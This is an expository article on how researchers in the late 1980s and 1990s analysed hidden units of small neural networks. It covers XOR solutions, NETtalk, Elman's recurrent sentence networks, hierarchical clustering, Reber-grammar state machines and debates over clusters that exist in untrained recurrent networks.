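# Hidden-unit analysis and rule extraction in 1990s neural networks

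## Small networks of the 1980s and 1990s and why people looked inside them

Hidden-unit analysis studies what the internal units of a trained neural network respond to and how they affect its output. Rule extraction rewrites a trained network as if-then rules or as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. Both developed in the late 1980s and 1990s around connectionism, the modelling of thought and perception with networks of simple neuron-like units. The networks were small, some with fewer than ten units. NETtalk, a well-known larger network that turned English spelling into speech sounds, had 309 units and 18,629 connections (Hinton, 1989, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*).

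Even the people who built these networks often did not know how they worked, because a learning procedure had set the connection strengths. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described the procedure that most of the field adopted. They wrote that they had no definitive answers about what kinds of internal representation it creates, and that the ones they had found so far surprised them.

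### A network with one hidden layer

A feedforward network passes activity in one direction, from input units through hidden units to output units. A hidden unit is a unit between input and output whose role comes from training and not from the designer. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a squashing function:

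hⱼ = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of input unit i, wⱼᵢ the weight from it to hidden unit j, and bⱼ the bias. The function σ is the logistic function, one of the S-shaped curves known as sigmoids. It turns a large negative total into a value near 0, a large positive total into a value near 1, and a total of zero into 0.5. Output units do the same thing with the hidden activations:

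yₖ = σ(cₖ + Σⱼ vₖⱼhⱼ)

The standard small example is exclusive-or (XOR), a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network with no hidden units cannot compute it, and the tutorial chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* proves this with four inequalities. Suppose the output unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and turns on when its total input exceeds a threshold θ. The unit must stay off for input 00, so θ is greater than 0. It must turn on for inputs 10 and 01, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. It must stay off for input 11, so w₁ + w₂ is less than θ. No numbers satisfy all four conditions.

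Two hidden units remove the obstacle. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, and sketched the general form of the solutions that training found. With two inputs, parity is XOR, and their scheme needs only a handful of numbers. All four weights from inputs to hidden units are +1, the hidden biases are −0.5 and −1.5, the weights from hidden units to output are +1 and −1, and the output bias is −0.5. Multiplying everything by ten makes the scheme work with smooth logistic units:

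| Input | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Total reaching output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.007 | 0.000 | −4.93 | 0.007 |
| 01 | 0.993 | 0.007 | +4.87 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | +4.87 | 0.992 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.993 | −4.93 | 0.007 |

The first hidden unit computes OR (at least one input is on) and the second computes AND (both are on). The output unit turns on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off.

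Hidden-unit space shows the same thing geometrically, with one axis per hidden unit and one point per input. The inputs 01 and 10 differ in both positions, yet they land on the same point, near (1, 0), while 00 and 11 land near (0, 0) and (1, 1). A single straight line can now separate the inputs whose correct output is 1 from those whose correct output is 0, which no line could do in the original space. This space is easy to draw on paper for two hidden units but impossible to draw for the eighty in NETtalk, and much of the work of the 1990s consisted of finding substitutes for such drawings.

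Backpropagation finds a network's weights without a designer setting them. It starts from small random weights, presents an input, computes the output and compares it with the desired one. It then works backwards from the output layer, using calculus to find how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Earlier methods lacked this backward step. As LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* explains, researchers could define the error of an output unit, which has a target, but not that of a hidden unit, which has none. Backpropagation calculates a hidden unit's error from the errors of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The procedure does not require a hidden unit to represent anything a person would recognise.

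Two networks of the same shape can compute XOR in different ways. Rumelhart and colleagues designed by hand a network with direct connections from inputs to output and one hidden unit, which detected when both inputs were on. They then trained a network of the same shape. After 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, its hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, and then turned off the output through a weight of −9.4. Both networks compute XOR, so an observer cannot tell from correct answers alone which method a network uses.

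### Sequences and prediction

A feedforward network has no memory of its previous input, which is a handicap for language. One remedy was to lay a whole sequence out side by side across the input units. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, objected that this fixes a maximum length in advance, and that the same pattern shifted by two positions becomes a quite different input. Elman's alternative was the simple recurrent network (SRN), which receives its own previous hidden-unit pattern together with the next input:

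hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

yₜ = σ(V hₜ + c)

In these equations, xₜ, hₜ and yₜ are the lists of input, hidden and output activations at step t. W, U and V are tables of weights that training adjusts, and b and c are biases. A set of "context units" holds the copy of hₜ₋₁. The connections that copy it have a fixed weight of 1.0, and the context units start at 0.5. Because hₜ₋₁ depended on hₜ₋₂, and so on back through the sequence, the hidden units can retain traces of much earlier symbols, and the same symbol can produce different hidden patterns depending on which symbols came before it.

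Elman trained such networks to predict the next symbol. The task is convenient because the sequence itself provides the correct answers. It also requires some sensitivity to order, unlike reproducing the current symbol, which a network could do without memory. The prediction error varies by position and falls where the network has learned a pattern that helps predict the next symbol.

In the first test, the input was a string of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the XOR of the two before it and the others were random. After 600 passes, the average error of a network with two hidden units dropped at every third bit, as it should. But the network was not keeping track of its place in the triplets. Its outputs showed that it applied the XOR rule at every position, including those where the rule was useless, which averaging the error had hidden. The hidden units also differed from those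 in the static version of the problem. One responded to runs of identical bits and the other to alternating bits.

Elman built a second sequence from the syllables "ba", "dii" and "guuu" in random order, coding each letter as six binary features, and gave this network 20 hidden units. After training, its error was high whenever a consonant was due and low on the vowels. But the error on the feature that marks a letter as a consonant stayed low throughout, so the network could anticipate that a consonant was coming but not which one. To do this, it had to keep track of how many vowels had passed. Elman points out that a feedforward network could learn which letter tends to follow which, but not patterns spanning more than two inputs. The error curve shows that the network kept something like a count, but not how the hidden units represented it.

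### Distributed representation

Hinton explains that whether reading the weights reveals what a network has learned depends on how the network represents concepts. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit, so a weight usually corresponds to a meaningful relation between two concepts. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts, so a single weight affects all of those concepts at once.

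Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to copy eight different inputs to its output through only three hidden units. Three on-off units have exactly eight combinations, enough to give each input its own binary code. Training often produced such a code, but in the run they published, some of the codes contained intermediate values such as (0.5, 0, 0). The first hidden unit was fully on for three of the eight inputs, half on for two and off for the other three. No ready word describes what that unit represents, and a weight leading out of it affects the output for five different inputs.

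Hinton adds that "local" and "distributed" describe the relation between a network and some vocabulary. A code that is distributed relative to one set of terms may be local relative to another, if someone can find the right terms. His own family-tree network is an example. It learned the relationships among 24 people, half of them English and half Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", it had to output the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were similar. The network then had to encode every person in six hidden units. No hidden unit stood for a person, but one came to encode nationality, another generation, and a third the branch of the family.

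So weights could sometimes be interpreted. Hinton found these features by displaying all 24 of a unit's incoming weights together, with each English person's weight above that of the Italian in the same family position. He could not have found them from any single weight. The training method also helped, because weights tended to decay towards zero unless they were reducing the error. Hinton had also drawn up the two family trees, so he knew what to look for.

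Most networks were harder to interpret. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky wrote in *Skeletonization* that opening up a connectionist network, like opening up a brain, reveals only "a big pile of goo". They blamed the number of units and connections, but they also showed that weights can mislead even when there are very few. A unit with large outgoing weights may matter little because its effects cancel, because the units it feeds are already near their limits or have weak connections of their own, or because its activity hardly varies. In a demonstration with four inputs, only input A was needed for a perfect answer, while B and C were partly correlated with that answer. The average weights on A, B and C were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, roughly in line with the correlations, yet deleting B or C barely changed the error. Mozer and Smolensky therefore proposed measuring a unit's relevance by the effect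 of removing it.

### What it would mean to take a network apart

Scientists often try to explain a system by dividing it into working parts. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, call the steps of this process decomposition and localization. Decomposition treats one activity of the whole system as the product of a few subordinate functions that interact very little. Localization assigns each function to a specific component. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) uses the study of language in the brain to show how such work progresses. Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex in 1861, and in 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different areas.

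Bechtel and Richardson allow that a component in this sense may be spread through the system. This matters for distributed representation, because a pattern over many hidden units could qualify as a component even where no single unit does. They also warn against careless inference from damage. In an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, removing a resistor may make a radio hum, but it does not follow that the resistor's function was to suppress hum.

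Whether the strategy succeeds depends on the system. In a decomposable system, each part works by its own principles and affects the others only through what it passes to them, so an investigator can study the parts separately. In an integrated system, the organisation of the whole, often through feedback, helps determine what each part does, so a part studied alone may no longer show the function it had in place. Bechtel later insisted that the parts of an integrated system still carry out specific tasks while influencing one another, even though they cannot be studied in isolation. His example is the macaque visual system, which has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them.

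The two-hidden-unit XOR network is clearly decomposable, because the OR unit would still compute OR if the AND unit were removed. The simple recurrent network is less likely to be decomposable, since every hidden unit feeds every other at the next step. In Bechtel and Richardson's view, researchers cannot settle in advance whether a system is decomposable, so they assume it has separate parts and see how well that assumption predicts what the system does.

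In a neural network, that test can use three kinds of information. Activation patterns are the hidden-unit values that different inputs produce, and they are the data for cluster analysis and principal component analysis. In the XOR network, they show that 01 and 10 map to the same point, but they don't show how the output unit uses it. Combining the activations with the weights does. For input 11, both hidden units are close to 1, but multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight shows that the first unit sends about +10 to the output and the second about −10.

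An analyst can collect a network's input-output behaviour, the list of answers 0, 1, 1, 0, without looking inside the network. Rules that reproduce this list correctly describe what the network does. They also correctly describe what the trained network with a single hidden unit does, even though no unit in that network computes AND.

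## Grouping hidden-unit patterns by similarity

In the late 1980s, researchers began to use hierarchical cluster analysis on networks with too many hidden units to plot. The procedure repeatedly joins the most similar patterns or groups, producing a tree. Biologists had long used it to classify organisms (Murtagh and Contreras, 2011, *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*).

### Building a tree

The analyst freezes the weights of a trained network, presents a set of inputs and records the hidden-unit pattern that each one produces. The next step is to compute the distance between every pair of patterns. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points in hidden-unit space:

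d(g, h) = √(Σⱼ (gⱼ − hⱼ)²)

Here g and h are two patterns, and j runs over the hidden units. The analyst joins the two closest patterns into a group, computes the group's distance from everything else, and repeats with the next closest pair until one group contains every pattern. With n patterns this takes n − 1 joins.

Take four patterns over two hidden units: A = (0.1, 0.1), B = (0.1, 0.3), C = (0.3, 0.4) and D = (0.6, 0.4). The distance from A to C is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. The full set is:

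| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| B | | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| C | | | 0.30 |

A and B are the closest pair, so they join first, at 0.20. The analyst then needs a rule for the distance between groups. One rule, complete linkage, uses the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. C is 0.36 from A and 0.22 from B, so its distance from the pair is 0.36. D is only 0.30 from C, so C and D join next. The two pairs then join at 0.58, the distance from A to D. The height of each join in the finished tree shows the distance at which it happened.

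Other joining rules can build a different tree from the same distances:

| Joining rule | Distance between two groups | First join | Second join | Third join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | Between their closest members | A with B, 0.20 | C with A and B, 0.22 | D with the rest, 0.30 |
| Average linkage | Mean over all pairs with one member in each group | A with B, 0.20 | C with A and B, 0.29 | D with the rest, 0.46 |
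| Complete linkage | Between their farthest members | A with B, 0.20 | C with D, 0.30 | The two pairs, 0.58 |

Complete linkage finds two pairs, while single and average linkage find a group of three and leave D on its own. According to *Versatile linkage* (2019), single linkage tends to produce elongated clusters, and complete linkage tends to produce tight clusters that don't merge easily with others. Sokal and Michener developed average linkage to avoid both extremes.

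The clusters also depend on the distance measure. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two patterns, so it treats (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4) as identical, although their Euclidean distance is 0.67. The analyst also decides whether to cluster every recorded pattern or average them first, for example into one mean pattern per word. Averaging makes the tree small enough to print, but it hides variation among the patterns averaged.

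Even with these choices settled, a tree usually distorts the distances. Murtagh and Contreras explain that distances read off a tree must satisfy a rule which ordinary distances need not: the distance between two items can never exceed the larger of their distances to any third item. A, B and C break this rule, because A and C are 0.36 apart while B is within 0.22 of both. In the complete-linkage tree, B and C meet only at the top, at 0.58, just as A and D do, although B and C are the second-closest of the six pairs. The procedure never undoes a join, so it cannot correct this. The reader also chooses the number of groups. Cutting this tree at a height of 0.25 gives three groups, and cutting it at 0.40 gives two.

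### Letters and sounds in NETtalk

An early and much-noticed use of the method was on NETtalk, a network that turned spelling into speech sounds. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes the network. It received seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one. The other six supplied context, which is necessary because the same English letter can have different sounds, like the "a" in "gave" and "have". Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, making 203 in all. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stood for features of articulation, such as voicing or position in the mouth, and five stood for stress and syllable boundaries.

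After training on the 1,000 most common English words, this network chose the correct sound 95% of the time. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82%. A larger version with 120 hidden units reached 98%. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested this version on a dictionary of 20,012 words without further training, it scored 77%, so it had evidently learned pronunciation patterns that also applied to words outside its training set.

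Looking at single units partly explained how the network did this. About 20% of the hidden units were strongly active for any given input. One responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the network organised its patterns by letter-to-sound correspondence, which pairs a letter with one of its pronunciations, such as "c" with its soft sound. They averaged the hidden-unit patterns for each of the 79 correspondences in the training words and clustered the averages using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

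Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels were then divided by letter, so different pronunciations of one letter tended to lie together. The consonants were grouped by a mixed scheme that depended more on similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, but the trees had the same hierarchy apart from some details. They concluded that the stable properties of such a network belong to groups of units, and thought the same might be true of the brain.

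The agreement between networks is good evidence that the tree reflects the task rather than an accident of one training run. But part of the hierarchy may come from how the researchers coded the sounds. The output code described vowels largely by height and tension, and consonants by voicing and manner of articulation, so the network had to produce quite different outputs for the two classes whatever method it used. The coding is less able to explain why vowels were grouped by letter, since one letter's pronunciations can have quite different output codes. Because the analysis averaged over words, it could not show how neighbouring letters changed the pattern for a given correspondence.

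### Words in Elman's sentence network

NETtalk's designers supplied the features of every sound, but Elman tested whether a simple recurrent network could find categories of words from word order alone. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from 29 nouns and verbs. It filled about 16 templates, each a sequence of word classes, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun. Each word had its own input unit, so every pair of words was the same distance apart (√2), and clustering the inputs would have revealed no categories.

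The network had 31 input units, two of them spare, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. Elman joined the sentences into one unbroken stream of 27,354 words and trained the network to predict the next word at each step, making six passes through the stream.

By the obvious measure, it did badly. A network can bring its error down from about 15.5 to 1.0 merely by turning off all its outputs, since only one of the 31 should be on, and training brought the error down only to 0.88. But nobody could predict these words with certainty. After "woman smash", several breakable objects are possible, and the best available answer is the probability of each. Backpropagation favours that answer. If an output unit should be on with probability p and has activation a, its expected squared error is

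p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²

which is smallest when a = p, as Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, point out.

Elman therefore calculated the true likelihoods from the training sentences. For every word in a sentence, Elman found all the other sentences that were identical up to that point and counted what came next. The network came close to these likelihoods, which were the best predictions the sentences allowed. Its error against them was 0.053, and the average cosine between its outputs and the likelihoods was 0.916, where 1 would mean that the proportions matched exactly.

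To see how, Elman froze the weights, ran the whole stream through once more and saved the hidden-unit pattern at each word. He then averaged the patterns for each word and clustered the 29 means. The tree split first into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided into those that required a direct object, those that could take one and those that never took one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included a group of breakable things and a group of foods.

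The sentence generator had used these categories, but the network could learn them only from word order. "Dragon" and "monster", for example, belong together because they appear before verbs such as "smash". According to Stanford University's *The Simple Recurrent Network*, how a word affects prediction in this small language corresponds closely to its category. The label "food" in the tree therefore means only a noun that occurs where "cookie" does. Elman states that the network had no information about the world, and quotes McClelland's comparison with learning a language by listening to the radio.

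Elman next tested the network, with its weights still frozen, on a word that was not in its training data. He replaced "man" with "zog", which had its own input pattern, throughout a new set of 10,000 sentences. In the resulting tree, "zog" stood in the same relation to the other words as "man" had in the original. Since the network had not been trained on "zog", the words around it must have determined its position, through the context units. Elman compares this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context.

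The result also shows how much of a word's average pattern comes from its neighbours, which is a reason for caution about the first tree. Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging could group words of the same category even in a network that had learned nothing. Plate suggested clustering individual occurrences as a check, and Elman did this for the whole stream. The resulting tree was too big to print, but its upper branches matched those of the first, and no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch.

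Elman printed the branches for some occurrences of "boy" and "girl". With a few exceptions, "boy" at the start of a sentence formed one cluster and "boy" at the end another, and the end-of-sentence cases grouped by the words before them. The branch for "girl" was arranged in much the same way. So the hidden-unit pattern identified the word and carried information about where it occurred, and position changed the patterns for both words similarly. A symbolic program would normally track this by attaching a separate index to each occurrence.

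### States of the Reber grammar

Elman's categories have no exact boundaries, so it is hard to mark a tree of them as right or wrong. A finite-state grammar provides a stricter test, because its designer knows exactly which states exist. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had devised for experiments on human learning. A string begins with B in state 0. At each state, a random choice between two letters adds a letter to the string and determines the next state:

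| State | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T, go to 1 | P, go to 2 |
| 1 | S, stay in 1 | X, go to 3 |
| 2 | T, stay in 2 | V, go to 4 |
| 3 | X, go to 2 | S, go to 5 |
| 4 | P, go to 3 | V, go to 5 |
| 5 | E, end of string | |

The string BTXSE follows these rules. BTSSPXSE, an example from Willamette University's *Reber Grammar*, breaks them because P cannot follow S in state 1. T, S, X, V and P each appear on two arrows of the grammar, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next. For example, in BTXX the first X can be followed by X or S, and the second by T or V.

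A simple recurrent network with only three hidden units learned to predict the next letter by training on 60,000 random strings averaging seven letters. Cleeremans and colleagues counted a letter as predicted if its output exceeded 0.3, and accepted a string if the network had predicted every letter in it. Of 70,000 strings built from random letters, 0.3% were grammatical. The network accepted all of those and rejected the rest. It also accepted all 20,000 strings generated from the grammar, and predicted correctly throughout strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had exceeded 30.

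Servan-Schreiber and colleagues printed the activations at each step for the string BTXXVV. Its first four letters show how one letter can lead to two predictions:

| String so far | State reached | Three hidden units | Strongest predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| BT | 1 | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| BTX | 3 | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
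| BTXX | 2 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

The two Xs produce patterns 0.69 apart, mainly because the first hidden unit drops from 0.74 to 0.06. States 1 and 3 allow the same two next letters, X and S, but the network has to distinguish the two states because an X leads from state 1 to state 3 but from state 3 to state 2. The third hidden unit is low in state 1 and high in state 3.

When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the patterns from a small set of strings, the main groups matched the states of the grammar, regardless of which letter had just arrived. Within a group, the patterns divided again by the path taken to that state. For example, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS all reach state 5, where the string must end, but their patterns formed separate subgroups. A true finite-state machine would be in the same state 5 whatever the path, so they called the network a "graded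 state machine".

The match with the grammar also depended on the size of the network. A network with 15 hidden units learned the same task with a third of the training, but only states 4 and 5 still had a single cluster each in its tree. The patterns for states 1, 2 and 3 split according to the arrow that had led to the state. State 4 could not have split in this way, because only one arrow leads to it. The 1991 paper describes the result with three units as the exception, because training so few units left little room for more than one pattern per state. A network can behave exactly like the grammar without having one pattern for each state, although an analyst who saw only the smaller network's tree might conclude otherwise.

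The letters that can come next sometimes depend on the route taken through the grammar. The researchers trained another 15-unit network on 21 of the 43 strings of three to eight letters that the grammar can generate. The length limit changes which letters are possible near the end. After TSSXXV, the network gave P an activation of 0.54 and V 0.48. The extra S in TSSSXXV left no room for an ending that began with P, and the activations became 0.02 and 0.97. The network also performed fairly well on the 22 strings it had not seen. In 165 predictions, it wrongly predicted a letter ten times and missed a permissible one ten times.

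The tree for this network sorted patterns into overlapping groups by predicted letter, current letter and route. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attribute this to two influences. Backpropagation makes patterns that must produce the same output more similar, while each incoming letter and its context also shape the pattern. The second influence does not require training. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found that an untrained network's patterns already clustered by letter and by route.

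### Distance and use

A tree can show which patterns lie near each other, subject to the distortions that the joining rule introduces. It cannot show whether the network makes any use of that nearness, because the calculation leaves out the weights. If two patterns g and h reach the output layer, the difference they make to the total input of output unit k is

Σⱼ vₖⱼ(gⱼ − hⱼ)

where vₖⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to that output. Euclidean distance counts a difference on every hidden unit equally. A difference of 0.8 on a unit whose outgoing weights are zero has no effect on the output, but it can put two patterns in separate branches. A difference of 0.1 on a unit with a weight of 20 adds 2 to the total, enough to raise an output from 0.50 to 0.88, and the tree may barely register it.

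Both kinds of mismatch occurred in the networks trained on Reber's grammar. In the length-limited task, the hidden-unit patterns for the final V of a string differed by route and so formed separate branches, although they all predicted the end of the string with maximum certainty.

The opposite case came from a harder grammar, in which a string beginning with T had to end with T and a string beginning with P had to end with P. The letters in between came from a shortened version of Reber's grammar and could be identical in both cases, so the network had to retain the first letter until the end. When the middle letters had the same probabilities after either opening, a 15-unit network predicted the right ending 75% of the time, the wrong one 6.3% of the time, and neither clearly in the remaining cases. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues then trained it on strings whose middle letters were slightly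 more likely to follow one route after T and another after P. After this training, it was right every time on test strings without the bias. The bias had made the first letter useful for predicting the middle letters, so training preserved it.

In the tree of patterns from this task, strings with the same middle letters were next to each other whether they began with T or P. The first letter changed the pattern only slightly, an effect the researchers call "shading". The final prediction depended on this small difference, but a reader looking for the main divisions would miss it.

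The tree alone is conclusive only when the distance between two patterns is zero. If two histories produce the same hidden-unit pattern, a simple recurrent network must treat them alike from then on, because it has no other memory. Some of the three-unit networks developed almost identical patterns for states 1 and 3, so they could not tell the first X in a string from the second.

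## Clusters that appear before any training

In recurrent networks, a good deal of the grouping in trees of hidden-unit patterns exists before training starts. Untrained baselines showed this by applying the same analysis to networks with random weights. The trees usually come from trained networks, so without such a baseline it is easy to credit their groups to training.

### Averages in a network that has learned nothing

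Elman published Plate's warning about averaging in a footnote to his word tree. The warning applies because words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their average patterns carry similar traces of what came before, even in an untrained network.

As a toy example, suppose a language alternates nouns and verbs, choosing at random between "boy" and "girl" and between "see" and "chase". In a simplified untrained network, the current word adds 1 unit of activity in a direction of its own, and the previous word adds 0.5 in another direction of its own. Since "boy" follows each verb half the time, its average pattern contains 1 for "boy" and 0.25 for each preceding verb. The average for "girl" contains the same two context terms, which cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, so the two nouns are √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart. The averages for "boy" and "see" share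 no terms, so they are √(1² + 1² + 4 × 0.25²) = 1.50 apart. A cluster tree of the four averages therefore separates nouns from verbs.

Elman clustered the individual occurrences to check that each lay closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of any other word. His trained network passed, but so does the untrained network in the example. Any two occurrences of "boy" are at most 0.71 apart, and every occurrence of "boy" is at least 1.41 from any occurrence of another word. With average linkage, the untrained network's occurrences also form a noun branch and a verb branch. The check shows that averaging did not hide overlap between words, but it does not show that training produced the categories. The accuracy of the predictions from Elman's network is better evidence of learning, because random output weights could not have achieved it.

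### Reber strings in untrained networks

In 1988, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that an untrained network already clustered its patterns by letter and by path. They used 12 strings from a reduced version of the Reber grammar and repeated the clustering at several stages of training. The distances in the untrained network's cluster tree were small, on a scale that went up only to 0.6, because the starting weights were small. They noted that larger starting weights would make an untrained network record even more of the path.

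After 100 passes of training, the path information in this first tree had almost disappeared. The network gave nearly the same predictions after the first S in the grammar as after the second, for example 0.33 for X in both cases, although the correct predictions differ. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain that the pattern for each letter was still changing from pass to pass, so adjustments to the weights from the context units cancelled out. Once the letter patterns had settled, the network could learn to use them as context. By about 700 passes it clearly distinguished the two occurrences of a letter, and the distances in the tree had more than doubled. Training had therefore rebuilt much of the path information in the later trees rather than preserving it from the first.

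Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same untrained tree. Kolen built a network with two hidden units and drew its weights at random from a standard normal distribution. Each of the five letters applied its own transformation to the hidden-unit pattern. As in any simple recurrent network, these transformations shared the same recurrent weights and differed only in the constants they added. Kolen fed in every Reber string of up to eight letters and clustered the resulting patterns, which grouped according to the last two letters of each string.

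In this grammar, the last two letters always determine the state:

| State | Possible last two letters |
|---|---|
| 1 | BT, TS, SS |
| 2 | BP, PT, TT, XT, XX, PX |
| 3 | TX, SX, VP |
| 4 | TV, XV, PV |
| 5 | XS, PS, VV |

A network that groups strings by their last two letters will therefore seem to have learned the states of the grammar. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery attributed to training recurrent networks did not depend on training. On this view, training mainly adjusts how the output units respond to clusters that exist without it. Kolen limited the criticism to recurrent networks and allowed that cluster analysis might be justified for feedforward ones.

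The conclusion goes somewhat too far. Each output unit can divide hidden-unit space with only one straight boundary, and the six groups of state 2 may be scattered across that space. Kolen acknowledges that straight boundaries would have trouble with the random patterns, and that training has to arrange the clusters to suit the output layer. The trees also differ. Kolen's random network placed strings ending in XS (state 5) next to strings ending in SS (state 1) because both end in S. The trained network with three hidden units grouped strings by state whatever their last letter, which a bias toward recent letters cannot explain. Such a bias better explains the split states in the 15-unit network.

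### Why recent symbols dominate

Kolen explained the clusters with the theory of iterated function systems, which describes what happens when several shrinking transformations act on a space one after another. One of Kolen's examples uses three transformations of a square with sides of length 1:

| Symbol | Transformation | Where the square goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.5y + 0.5) | Top left quarter |
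| 2 | (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.5y) | Bottom left quarter |
| 3 | (x, y) → (0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y) | Bottom right quarter |

Symbol 1 moves any point to the top left quarter. The previous symbol determines which part of that quarter the point lands in, the symbol before it determines a smaller area within that part, and so on. The point's position thus records the sequence, with the most recent symbol having the largest effect. A cluster tree of such points divides them first by the last symbol and then by the one before it.

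The hidden units of a simple recurrent network behave in much the same way when their weights are small. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, so a difference between two hidden-unit patterns shrinks at each step unless the recurrent weights stretch it by a factor of more than four. In 2004, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound. Suppose that for every symbol s, the transformation fₛ brings any two patterns x and y closer by at least a factor C, which is less than 1:

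|fₛ(x) − fₛ(y)| ≤ C |x − y|

If two histories end in the same r symbols, the network applies the same r transformations to both, and the distance between them shrinks r times. Before that, they can be no further apart than the diameter of the space, which for N hidden units with activations between 0 and 1 is √N. So at the end:

distance ≤ Cʳ × √N

If C = 0.5 and two sequences end in the same three symbols, the resulting states are at most an eighth of the diameter apart, which is 0.125 × 1.41 = 0.18 for two hidden units. The three transformations of the square reach this limit exactly. From the opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), the sequence 1, 2, 3 leads to (0.5, 0.125) and (0.625, 0.25), which are 0.18 apart.

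The bound guarantees only that histories with the same ending lie close together. Histories with different endings form separate clusters only if the transformations for different symbols send patterns to regions that do not overlap. Kolen suggested that when a network starts from small weights, much of its training time goes to separating these regions.

The bound also limits what an untrained network can remember. With 16 hidden units and C = 0.5, the last ten symbols determine the whole pattern to within 0.004, whatever came earlier. Such a network therefore resembles a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of recent ones. Tiňo and colleagues called this tendency "architectural bias", a term from Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, who had also found useful structure in untrained recurrent networks but had not explained it.

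### How well untrained clusters predict

Kolen had argued that the clusters reveal nothing useful about how a network processes its task, but Tiňo and colleagues disagreed. Histories with the same recent symbols often have similar continuations, so a cluster of such histories should help predict what comes next.

To test this, they ran a training sequence through a network with fixed weights and recorded its hidden-unit patterns. They divided the patterns into at most 300 groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each pattern to the nearest of k central points. For each group, they counted which symbols followed its patterns and used the proportions as predictions. This procedure ignores the output weights, so it works on an untrained network. They compared the procedure with Markov models, including a variable-length kind that looks further back only where that helps.

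One test sequence came from a laser whose intensity varied chaotically. Tiňo and colleagues converted each of 10,000 successive changes in intensity into one of four symbols, for large and small rises and falls, and kept the last 2,000 for testing. Another sequence came from an artificial language in which the second half of each string repeats the first in reverse, with 3 replacing 1 and 4 replacing 2, as in 1243. Matching the two halves requires remembering the entire first half, which no model with a fixed memory can do for strings of every length.

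The scores below are averages over ten runs for networks with 16 hidden units. A score is higher when the model gave the test symbols lower probabilities. Perfect prediction scores 0, and giving all four symbols equal probability scores 1.

| Predictor | Laser | Mirrored strings |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
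| Outputs of trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser sequence, the untrained clusters beat the Markov model, and training improved on them only slightly. A score of 0.17 corresponds to giving the correct symbol a probability of about 0.79, and 0.14 to about 0.82. Someone who saw only the trained network's score might overestimate how much it had learned from training.

Training mattered far more for the mirrored strings. Even an ideal predictor could not score below 0.477, because it could not tell from the first half of a string where the second half would begin. Training closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained score and that limit.

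Only the network's weights were untrained; the method still learned the proportions for each group from thousands of training symbols. The result therefore shows that random recurrent weights sort histories usefully, not that a random network can predict. Tiňo and colleagues used this result to answer Kolen. They accepted that training had not created the clusters but maintained that the clusters were still meaningful. They argued that, to find out how much a network has learned, researchers should compare it with variable-length Markov models and with clusters from the same network before training.

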